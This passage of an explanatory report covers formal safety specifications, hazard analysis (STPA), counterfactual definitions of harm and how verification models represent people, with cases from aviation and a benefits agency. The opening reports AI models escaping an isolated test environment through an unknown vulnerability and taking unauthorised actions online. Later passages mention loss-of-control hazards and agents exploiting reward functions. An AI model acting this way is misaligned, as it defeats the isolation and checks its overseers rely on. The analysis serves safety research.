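An AI system can also break out of its own isolation. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The assumption of isolation was plausible when the test began, but the models made it false. Unlike an aircraft, a capable AI agent may search for weaknesses in its surroundings, so a world model that treats those surroundings as fixed may be wrong for that reason alone. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the model also took unauthorised actions online, but the testers had never assumed isolation. They had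 deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the misconfiguration sooner. The simplest check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the test network, and to refuse to start the tests if the attempt succeeds. The earliest known incident dates from January, but nobody at either company noticed the open connection for months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look.

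### Warning signs by type of gap

The misconfigured tests and the Warsaw landing both involve a false environment assumption, but they have separate rows below because the signs to look for are different.

| Type of gap | Case | Warning sign | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | Wi-Fi handshake and KRACK | One component depends on a condition that no theorem about the other components establishes | Compare the model with the full standard, including retries and resets |
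| False environment assumption: sensors | Lufthansa flight 2904 | The system infers a fact about the world from sensors, and nobody has listed the situations in which the inference fails | Ask operators for counterexamples in both directions, and look for one circumstance that defeats every backup |
| False environment assumption: isolation | Misconfigured AI tests | The only evidence of isolation is a prompt, a contract or a configuration file | Try to connect outwards from inside, before and during each run |
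| Gap at the edges | IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | Unverified code handles the network, the disk or error messages | Inject faults at the boundary, and give the verifier a false claim to reject |
| Wrong specification text | ML-KEM decompression in libcrux | The project reports a proof as complete, but the build skips it | Run the specification on inputs with known answers, and run every proof with nothing admitted |

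## Turning a harm into a formal property

The daily spending cap did not stop a fraudulent supplier from taking $10,000, because the company had chosen a formula before working out which harms it wanted to prevent. Safety engineers have a procedure for identifying the harms first, and researchers have begun to use it on AI agents. The procedure does not settle whether a property should forbid a harm, limit its probability, or compare it with what would otherwise have happened. This choice matters because the same system can satisfy one of these properties and violate another.

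### Losses, hazards and control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method from MIT that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described in a 2018 handbook. It treats an accident as a failure to control a process, which can happen without any part breaking. This approach suits AI because an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) observes.

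The method has four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards, diagram who or what controls each process, list the unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that could cause them. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. *E-LENS* (2025) counts lost fairness and reputation as losses, so the method covers more than physical damage. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment.

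For the purchasing agent, the start of an analysis might look like this:

- Loss: the company pays for goods it never receives.
- Hazard: the company has paid a large sum for goods that nobody has confirmed receiving.
- Unsafe control action: the agent pays a supplier again while earlier orders are still outstanding.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) provides a checklist for working out what happens if each control action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. If `pay` is absent, the office runs out of paper. If it is mistimed, the payment goes out before anything has arrived.

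We can now write the property. Let `unconfirmed` be the total the agent has paid for goods nobody has confirmed receiving. `unconfirmed` must never exceed $500, so the fraudulent supplier gets at most $500. Anyone who questions this rule can trace it back to a hazard and a loss, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) treats that trace as the justification for each requirement. However, the rule means one slow but honest supplier can hold up every other purchase. It also adds the environment assumption that staff confirm only goods that have arrived.

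A team can instead start from what it wants the system to do. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) use a language model to break driving goals into conditions and translate these into logical rules. Automated tools then check the rules for contradictions and for breaches of stated safety conditions. For example, one condition for responding correctly to a sudden obstacle is that the driver brakes hard. In a hazard analysis, the team would look for situations where hard braking is itself unsafe, such as when a lorry is close behind. The tools would not detect this danger unless somebody had already written a safety condition about the lorry.

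### From a leaked appointment to two specifications

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when there is already a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting to 3 pm and mentions the appointment in its email to Bob, even though there is no attacker and each tool works as intended.

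To find the losses, Doshi and colleagues list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and invert the answers. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt news of changes, so a delay is a loss. The team then writes a requirement in ordinary language for each, and refines it into a specification:

1. The details of an event are private to the people attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain anything private to its recipient.
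2. The agent must follow every change to an event directly with one email to each attendee.

The team modelled the agent in Alloy, a formal language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without these policies, the analyser quickly found leaks. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people. Checking that the agent could still do these tasks matters because policies that blocked every action would also prevent leaks.

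The formulas still leave out some of the meaning. The requirement is for "prompt" notice, but the specification sets only the order of the steps, not the time between them. Read strictly, the first specification also forbids telling Bob the new time, because the agent derived it from the private appointment. An email that omits the new time would satisfy both specifications but be useless to Bob. The design lets the user approve sharing private information, and the agent would need that approval to tell Bob the new time. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for what is private.

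Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one narrow task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a broader system, a coding agent inside a generic frontier AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They defined six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. This constraint is sensible, but nobody can prove anything about it until someone defines a scale for comparing safeguards with capabilities.

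Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly identify different hazards from the same documents. STPA makes such judgements easy to audit, but it has no test for a missing hazard. Language models can help find more hazards, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they worked through its checklist effectively. But the model can also go wrong, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool and derives 29 principles for it, each enforced at a specific point in the code.

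### Forbidding, bounding and comparing

Once the hazard has a name, the property can take one of three forms. For the purchasing agent they might be:

- Forbid a state: `unconfirmed` ≤ 500 at every moment.
- Bound a probability: Pr(fraud costs more than $1,000 in a month) ≤ 0.01.
- Compare with an alternative: E[max(0, *L*_agent − *L*_clerk)] ≤ $20, where *L*_agent is the month's loss to fraud, *L*_clerk is what the loss would have been with the clerk who used to do the buying, and E is the average over possible months.

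Any of them can also carry a deadline for stopping or undoing the damage.

Forbidding a state is the simplest option, and it needs no probabilities. It works when the system can always avoid the state, but no one can guarantee that a self-driving car will never hurt anyone while driving. Bounding a probability allows for such cases, but the world model must then contain believable numbers, such as how often suppliers cheat. Those numbers may change once fraudsters learn that a machine does the buying. A comparison needs the most detailed world model, because the model must describe what the clerk would have done during a month in which the clerk did not act.

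The forms can be combined. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with systems that help an expert classify something by narrowing down the options. Harm occurs when an expert who would have been right alone gets it wrong with the system's help. The method keeps the expected amount of this harm below a limit the user sets, so it bounds a comparison between the expert's results with and without the system.

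### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Some harms show up only when an outcome is compared with what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent (for treatment 1, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), so a specification that limits the probability of death to 20 per cent accepts either. Yet according to the paper, doctors favour treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment.

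To count those patients, Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent traits. Half are robust, meaning that they recover untreated. Forty per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only patients who are resistant and not robust, and they would have died anyway, so it harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient, including the robust ones. Patients who are both robust and allergic make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the total, so treatment 2 harms one patient in ten.

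Their general definition compares an action *a* with a default action *ā*. In context *x*, with outcome *y*, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default might have produced, and U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. In words: given what did happen, work out how much better off the person would have been under the default, and average over the possibilities. The max discards cases in which the person would have been worse off. Those count as benefit, in a separate sum.

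Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The gain alone therefore doesn't distinguish treatment 1 (0.3 − 0 = 0.3) from treatment 2 (0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3). They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only contexts, actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent but reduced the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent.

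The 10 per cent figure depends on the world model's assumption that robustness and allergy are independent. A trial gives each patient one treatment or none, so it can measure how many patients are robust and how many are allergic, but not how many are both. Treatment 2 harms nobody if every allergic patient would have died of the disease anyway, and 20 per cent of patients if every allergic patient is robust, yet the recovery rates are the same in both cases. A proof that treatment 2 harms at most one patient in ten would therefore contain an assumption about the environment that outcome statistics alone cannot confirm.

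### How the baseline changes the verdict

So far the default has been no treatment. In the same model, other defaults give other answers:

| Default action | Harm from no treatment | Harm from treatment 1 | Harm from treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

Suppose a regulator allows harm of up to 12 per cent. Treatment 2 passes if the default is no treatment, but fails if the default is treatment 1. If the default is treatment 2, treatment 1 fails, because 16 per cent of patients die under it who would have survived under treatment 2.

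The zeros on the diagonal mean that a developer who makes its current practice the default has made that practice harmless by definition. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and that choosing it does not imply moral approval. They suggest using no treatment as the default when measuring a drug's intrinsic harm, and the clinical guideline when assessing a negligent doctor. But they offer no general method for choosing a default, so the person writing the specification has to defend the choice.

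Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility *d* in place of a default action. It represents how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An action *x* that leads to outcome *o* harms the person if

1. the utility of *o* is below *d*, and
2. for some alternative action *x*′ and some better outcome *o*′, doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′.

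The harm is strict if, in addition, *x*′ would not really have left the person worse off than *o*.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here. The outcome must change when *x*′ replaces *x*, but the analyst may hold some other facts as they actually were. Holding facts fixed handles cases with a backup cause. If a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him, he would have died even without the heart attack. But if the analyst holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, the man would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

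Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends this to amounts of harm and returns to the two treatments, with being cured as the default utility. Treatment 2 now harms the 20 per cent of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms the 16 per cent who die under it but would have survived treatment 2. By the same count, treating nobody harms 46 per cent.

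The two groups disagree about which result is absurd. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that turns everyone away counts as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues object to calling treatment 1 harmful when most people would call it less effective for some patients. The first objection is weaker against Richens and colleagues' full proposal, which maximises expected utility minus λ times expected harm. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so a hospital choosing between them would turn patients away only if λ were above 3. But a safety specification that only limits harm relative to doing nothing gives no weight to benefits, so a system that does nothing will satisfy it. ARIA, a British research agency, has proposed such a limit.

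A default utility does not remove the modeller's discretion either. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path, eight seconds from collision. The standard allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to respond to an alert, and the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer's model has two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. Doing nothing would have been worse for Bob, so the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob maintains that with a warning he could have swerved round the obstacle. If the model includes the option of alerting him, and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. A proof that the car never strictly harms its driver could therefore succeed in one model of the same crash and fail in another, so anyone judging such a proof should first check which options the model includes.

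Holding facts fixed can also produce odd results. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death, and so as harm, even though no rescue could have succeeded.

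### Young's argument that no specification of harm is complete

If experts cannot agree on whether one death counts as harm, perhaps nobody can list every harm. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that a complete list is impossible in principle, regardless of data or effort.

Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about O. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is

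I(O; I) < H(O)

which means that some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch is short. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine O completely, which is a contradiction.

The theorem depends on the premise that O is external. Information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) is at most H(O), and the two are equal whenever the specification determines O. A specification can do this even if O is defined elsewhere. For example, a bank's fee schedule is external to the spending program, but a programmer can copy it exactly. If "external" instead means that O contains something no specification could capture, the theorem holds, but only because the premise already assumes the conclusion.

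Young also argues that no formal system can be guaranteed to match the meaning of "harm", because people mean different things by the word and its meaning therefore has positive entropy. Young calls this a conjecture, and the supporting argument has a gap, since positive entropy does not rule out an exact match. The result of a coin toss is also uncertain, but a written record of it removes all the uncertainty. Another problem is the proposal to measure the entropy, H(O), by how much people disagree. Where people disagree about what is harmful, there may be no single true classification for a specification to match.

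Young's examples are more persuasive than the theorem. Chemotherapy can be harmful or beneficial depending on its purpose, and people may discover bias in an algorithm only years after deployment. These examples are good reasons to expect any list of harms to be incomplete, an empirical claim that doesn't need a proof. That incompleteness counts against a blanket ban on harming humans, like the sample specification from Dalrymple and colleagues, because "harm" there is supposed to cover every kind of harm.

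This objection is much weaker against a specification of named hazards. A proof that the purchasing agent never has more than $500 outstanding still holds even though the specification omits privacy, fairness and everything else. Young accepts that verification can reduce uncertainty about harm, and suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

The reply has a limit, because preventing one hazard can make another more likely. A calendar agent bound only by the privacy specification could comply by never emailing anyone, but the specification about notifying attendees prevents that. An agent under strong pressure to perform will tend to find such gaps, as Young points out about systems that learn to exploit their reward functions. So people who list hazards should ask what the system would do instead if each one were ruled out.

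### Who sets the acceptable risk

The $500 limit, the 12 per cent, λ and *d* each reflect a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and the person who makes it is often not the one who would suffer the harm. Doshi and colleagues leave it to developers to decide which losses are worth addressing and how much risk to accept. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the developer's point of view and treat society as a higher-level stakeholder with losses of its own. They do this to keep the analysis manageable, and they say it appears to understate the stakes. If someone steals a model, the developer loses intellectual property, while everyone else may face a dangerous system in unknown hands. A theft risk acceptable to the company may be far too high for the public. Even if the public deliberated about the risk, somebody would still have to turn the outcome into numbers.

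Getting those numbers by asking people is hard. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient choosing between medication that keeps an illness stable and surgery that usually cures it but is occasionally fatal. Given the same medical facts, surgery minimises expected harm for a patient who considers anything short of full health unacceptable, while medication minimises it for one who has grown used to taking it. Beckers and colleagues also cite experiments in which people chose differently in a low-value and a high-value setting, though they knew the setting did not affect the odds. It is therefore safer to ask people about the situation the system will face than about their tolerance for risk in general.

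The obvious way to combine the answers is to add up everyone's expected harm, which assumes that one unit of harm to one person equals one unit to another and ignores who suffers. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total is the same whether they are chosen at random or all belong to one poor community. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set margin. If all 1,000 come from a community of 5,000, the community's average harm is 0.2, compared with 0.01 for the population, so a margin of 0.1 would trigger the penalty. But the penalty protects only groups that someone has listed in advance.

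Beckers and colleagues also consider adjusting probabilities to match how people feel about them. In their example, a car driven at the speed limit has a fatal accident once in a million trips, and one driven at 80 per cent of the limit has one once in two million. Most people prefer the faster car even when they know this, and a formula can reproduce their preference by treating the tiny probabilities as zero. The formula is plausible as a description of drivers, but using it in a safety specification would be a serious mistake, because over 100 million trips the difference is 50 deaths. Beckers and colleagues leave it to policy-makers to weigh how people judge risks against how they should judge them.

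A specification can set a separate limit for each affected group instead of using a single total, so that one group's gain can't hide another's loss. However, it may be impossible for any system to meet every limit. A verifier can sometimes prove that the limits are incompatible, but it can't determine which one to relax.

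## Putting human decisions and institutions into the model

A limit on harm often holds only because somebody acts. A pilot climbs when told to, a caseworker rejects a bad decision, or a court makes a company pay. Anyone who wants to prove such a limit has to decide how the world model represents these people, and leaving them out is also a decision. Most formal models do one of four things:

| How the model treats people | What a proof can conclude | Where the conclusion stops applying |
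|---|---|---|
| It leaves them out | The machine behaves as specified | Wherever the outcome depends on what somebody does next |
| They always comply | The outcome is safe if everyone follows instructions | The first time somebody doesn't |
| They may do anything physically possible | The outcome is safe whatever they do | Nowhere, but often no such theorem is true |
| They have response times and error rates | The outcome is safe, or harm is rare enough, for people within those numbers | When real people fall outside the numbers |

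A model that lets people do anything gives the strongest theorem, so it is worth trying first, but the proof works only where the machine can prevent the harm by itself. Assuming that people follow instructions makes proofs short, but it is risky. Aviation has long assumed that pilots will comply and will respond within a set time, and both assumptions have failed in accidents.

### The Überlingen collision

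TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a cockpit device that detects nearby aircraft. If two equipped aircraft get dangerously close, their devices coordinate to issue instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS does not fly the aircraft, so it works only if the pilots comply.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 with two pilots and a Tupolev TU154M with 69 people on board were on crossing courses at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigation bureau, BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). At 21:34:49 the controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict too late, began telling the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing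 to descend. The Boeing crew followed theirs. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

Either source of instructions alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. BFU writes that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended.

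The safety of TCAS therefore depends on the environment assumption that each crew follows its advisory at once. According to the BFU, this is the only response compatible with the design. But the documents that should have ensured this response undermined it. The Tupolev's operations manual gave priority to instructions from air traffic control, and the crew largely did what the manual said. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, and one international rulebook left pilots free to use their best judgement.

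The designers had considered crews who do the opposite of what TCAS advises. TCAS can reverse an advisory, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft were descending almost level with each other, and the conditions were never met.

TCAS did not rest on a machine-checked proof, but in 1997 John Lygeros and Nancy Lynch proved by hand a lower bound on the vertical distance between two aircraft, assuming that one gets a climbing advisory and the other a descending one. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) recount this in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. At Überlingen the advisories were opposite, as the proof requires, but no such bound can hold if one crew does not fly its advisory.

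### The response time assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. This aircraft had no machine-checked proof either. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and quickly counter an unwanted MCAS movement, and federal guidance put the response time at about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

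Four seconds was too short and, more fundamentally, Boeing had tested pilots' responses under unrealistic conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. A real fault also shakes the control column and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the tests did not measure how fast pilots respond to the movement while all of that is happening. MCAS could also act again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it, so a single prompt response did not end the emergency.

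### How the ACAS X proofs represent a pilot

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. It is meant to keep other aircraft out of an imaginary cylinder around the aircraft using it, with a radius of 500 feet and extending 100 feet above and below. For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out the positions and speeds from which following it keeps the other aircraft out of the cylinder. They checked their proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

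Their pilot is neither perfectly obedient nor completely free. Take an advisory to climb at a vertical speed of at least *v*_lo:

1. For up to δ seconds the pilot may do anything, provided that the vertical acceleration stays within a limit *a*_d.
2. After that, at every moment, the aircraft's vertical speed *v* and acceleration *a* must satisfy *v* ≥ *v*_lo or *a* ≥ *a*_lo. The pilot has either reached the advised speed or is accelerating towards it.

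Under the ACAS X design, pilots have five seconds to respond to an advisory and are then expected to accelerate at *g*/4 or more. The limit *a*_d is usually *g*/2. These values leave a lot of room for pilot error. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb, and the pilot pushes the nose down at *g*/2 for the full five seconds. The aircraft loses ½ × 16.1 × 5² ≈ 201 feet and is then descending at 80 feet per second. Stopping the descent at *g*/4 takes ten more seconds and another 402 feet. The proof therefore has to cover an aircraft that drops about 600 feet after receiving an advisory to climb.

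This model covers a crew that is slow or briefly confused, but not the Tupolev crew, which was still descending 36 seconds after its advisory. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which builds on this work, also describes the models as safe under assumptions and gives the pilot's reaction time as its example.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared their conditions with the tables that ACAS X uses to choose advisories. The comparison covered 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advisory, for 16 settings of delay and acceleration, and took about eight days on a computer cluster. They call it a thorough test rather than a verification, because it didn't check values between the sampled points and assumed perfect knowledge of where both aircraft are.

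A state counted as a counterexample if, even allowing for later corrections, the tables chose an advisory that failed the conditions when another would have passed. In one series of settings, the modelled pilot holds almost steady before complying. Lengthening the delays before the first and second advisories take effect, from 0 and 1 seconds to 5 and 7, cut the counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million. Slow pilots leave fewer provably safe alternatives, and a state without one can't count as a counterexample. The number of states with no provably safe advisory rose from 11.03 billion to 11.64 billion, so the drop in counterexamples does not show that ACAS X is safer with slow pilots.

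Assuming that pilots comply perfectly is not always safest either. In one encounter, an aircraft was climbing towards another that was 600 feet higher and descending. Without an advisory, they would have passed each other safely. The ACAS X tables issued "do not climb", and a pilot who obeyed immediately would have come dangerously close to the other aircraft unless a later advisory corrected the first. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was already changing it.

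The model also includes the other crew, which flies straight at a constant speed in the 2016 proofs. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops this assumption and treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The other pilot may manoeuvre in the worst possible way, within a limit on acceleration. Some limit is necessary because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. For the Boeing crew at Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew was this kind of opponent, although it meant no harm.

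The newer theorem, by Cleaveland and colleagues, gives a stronger guarantee about the other pilot but a weaker one about one's own. Jeannin and colleagues prove that every response within the stated bounds is safe, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues prove only that some manoeuvre avoids the collision, not that a pilot would find and fly it. A summary such as "proved safe even if the other aircraft behaves badly" omits this difference, so a reader should check whether a theorem covers every permitted human action or only shows that a safe one exists.

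### An approval step for suspending benefits

Now take an invented case with no physics in it. An agency uses an AI agent to find benefit payments that should stop. The agent flags 1,000 payments a day, and 5 per cent of the flags, or 50, are wrong. The payment program accepts a suspension only with a caseworker's approval attached, and a proof checker has confirmed the property

for every suspension *s*, approved(*s*).

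The agency could truthfully say that a human approves every decision. But the model contains no caseworker, only a record of approval.

Five caseworkers work 480 minutes a day each, and a real review takes 20 minutes, so together they can read 5 × 480 / 20 = 120 files a day. They approve the other 880 unread because nobody has given them another way to clear the queue. If the 120 files are a random sample, 6 of them are wrong flags. Reading catches 80 per cent of errors, so the caseworkers stop 4.8 of the 50 wrong suspensions, and the other 45.2 take effect.

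More generally, with *F* flags a day, an error rate *e*, *C* files read (at most *F*) and a catch rate *c*, the number of wrong suspensions is

N = F × e × (1 − c × C / F)

The formula shows which changes would help. Doubling the staff to ten would lower N only to 40, and training the five caseworkers to catch every error they read would lower it to 44. If the agent raised only 120 flags a day with the same error rate, N would be 1.2. The agency's problem is the volume of flags, which the theorem about approvals doesn't address because it holds at any volume.

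Appeals might seem to repair this. Suppose a third of the wrongly suspended people appeal, which makes 15 a day, and so do a tenth of the 950 rightly suspended, which makes 95. The appeals office can hear 20 of these 110 cases a day, in order of arrival, and always decides correctly. Several properties that sound alike now come apart:

| Property | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every suspension has a caseworker's approval | Yes | The program enforces it |
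| A caseworker has read the file behind every suspension | No | 880 a day go through unread |
| At most 10 wrong suspensions take effect each day | No | About 45 do |
| Every wrong suspension is eventually reversed | No | About 30 of the 45 people never appeal |
| Every appeal is eventually heard | Yes | The office works through the queue in order |

The last property is true but nearly useless. The queue grows by 90 cases a day, so after 20 working days it holds 1,800, and anyone who joins at that point waits 90 working days for a hearing. A useful version would include a deadline based on how long a household can manage without the money.

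The agency could instead forbid any suspension until a caseworker has read the file. Then the second property holds, and only 1.2 wrong suspensions take effect each day. But 880 more flags a day go unexamined, and most of those payments should stop. This may well be the better policy, but somebody has to choose it, and the original theorem did not show that a choice was needed.

European law already distinguishes the ability to overrule a machine from a signature. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) and override its output. From December 2027, these duties will apply to systems that decide on public benefits. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a regulator can observe procedure, such as whether someone was assigned and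 trained, but can hardly observe whether that person could really overturn a decision. In the benefits example, approved(*s*) records that a procedure was followed, not whether the person approving could have overturned the decision.

### Rules, incentives and discretion

The 20 minutes and the 80 per cent depend on the agency as well as on the caseworkers. Modelling the agency as an institution means asking what its rules require, what its staff gain or lose by each choice, and where it relies on their judgement.

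Written rules can differ from practice. In Zurich, staffing on the night of the collision did not follow the approved roster. BFU found that management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times while the other rested. A model built from the roster would therefore have included a second controller who was not in the room. The controller on duty had also been working alone during an earlier loss of separation, in May 2001. The company responded by holding a half-hour debriefing and adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but on the night of the collision the radar was in a fallback mode for maintenance and did not show that scale.

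Incentives can change the numbers in a model. If caseworkers have to write a justification to reject a flag but only have to click to approve it, they will catch fewer errors than they could. The agency also saves money when it wrongly suspends a benefit, and the claimant bears the loss. A model with a fixed catch rate cannot represent these incentives.

Rules are the easiest part of an institution to formalise. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for legislation, in 2021. Programmers write the code next to the article of law it implements so that a lawyer can check them together. Laws typically set out a general rule and then exceptions to it, sometimes many pages later, and Catala has the same structure. Suppose one article says to suspend payment if a claimant misses an appointment, and another says never to suspend payment to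 someone in hospital. If the programmer has not ranked the two, the program reports a conflict for a hospital patient who misses an appointment, instead of picking one. Catala's developers proved that the central step in translating it into executable code is correct. They also encoded the French rules on family benefits and found an error in the official implementation.

This kind of collaboration also addresses a problem that Kumar and Jha (2026) describe in *The Missing Layer*. Experts in a field cannot write formal specifications directly, so translating what they mean becomes a bottleneck.

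Catala cannot supply the judgement a law leaves to officials. If payment continues for a claimant who had "good reason" to miss the appointment, somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and the program receives that decision as an input. The facts are also inputs, so all 50 wrong flags could come from correct calculations on wrong information, for example because an appointment letter was sent to an old address. A proof about the program would show that each decision follows from the law *given those inputs*.

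### A Lean-checked model of penalties

Models can also cover an institution's future behaviour, as Bauer's does for English courts. In the model, a firm sells expert work produced with AI and says that competent people stand behind it. Clients cannot see whether this is true. The firm can make the claim credible by promising to pay a multiple of the client's loss if the work fails, because the promise would cost too much for a firm without such people. But English courts do not enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer examines what multiple they will enforce if they treat preserving human oversight as a legitimate interest.

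Let *m* be the multiple that firms and clients expect courts to enforce, where 1 means plain compensation. Let *F*(*m*) be the share of cases in which a promise of that size would be convincing, and λ the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest. The expected multiple then moves towards

D(m) = 1 + λ × F(m)

For England, Bauer sets λ to 3. An expectation of 1.5 leads to 1.03, and an expectation of 2.1 leads to 2.6. Expectations below 1.77 fall to 1, and those above it rise to 4. If insurers withdraw cover, firms cannot afford large promises. If this lasts long enough, the expected multiple can fall below 1.77 and stay there after the cover returns.

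The last result sounds like a machine-checked prediction about English law. Its parts have very different support:

| Status | Content |
|---|---|
| Checked in Lean | Seventeen theorems about order. For example, a function that never decreases has a lowest and a highest fixed point (a value that it leaves unchanged), and a sequence that starts below a fixed point never crosses it |
| Proved on paper or computed | How many fixed points there are, the threshold of 1.77, and how long a recovery takes |
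| Assumed | Courts recognise the interest exactly when a promise of the expected size would convince clients, and every contract names the highest multiple the courts might allow |
| Calibrated | λ = 3, from a case in which a fourfold rate survived review |

The seventeen theorems depend on no axioms in Lean, but that result concerns only the logic, and the model still makes assumptions about courts. Bauer calls the assumption about recognition "load-bearing" and acknowledges knowing of no judgment that supports it. A single ruling against the interest would set λ to 0 for that jurisdiction and remove the higher multiple from the model.

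The threshold also depends on how the contracts work. Bauer considers a version in which courts that recognise the interest enforce the expected multiple rather than the highest one. The function becomes 1 + (*m* − 1) × *F*(*m*), which is never greater than *m*, so there is no longer a threshold above which expectations rise. The seventeen theorems also hold for this version. They don't establish whether the multiple stays down if errors become easier to prove in court, because that change raises the whole function and the theorem about permanent decline excludes it. The AI Act's requirement to keep logs tends to make errors easier to prove.

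None of this makes the model useless. It shows which legal assumption matters most and what evidence would refute it.

### Guesses, ranges and worst cases

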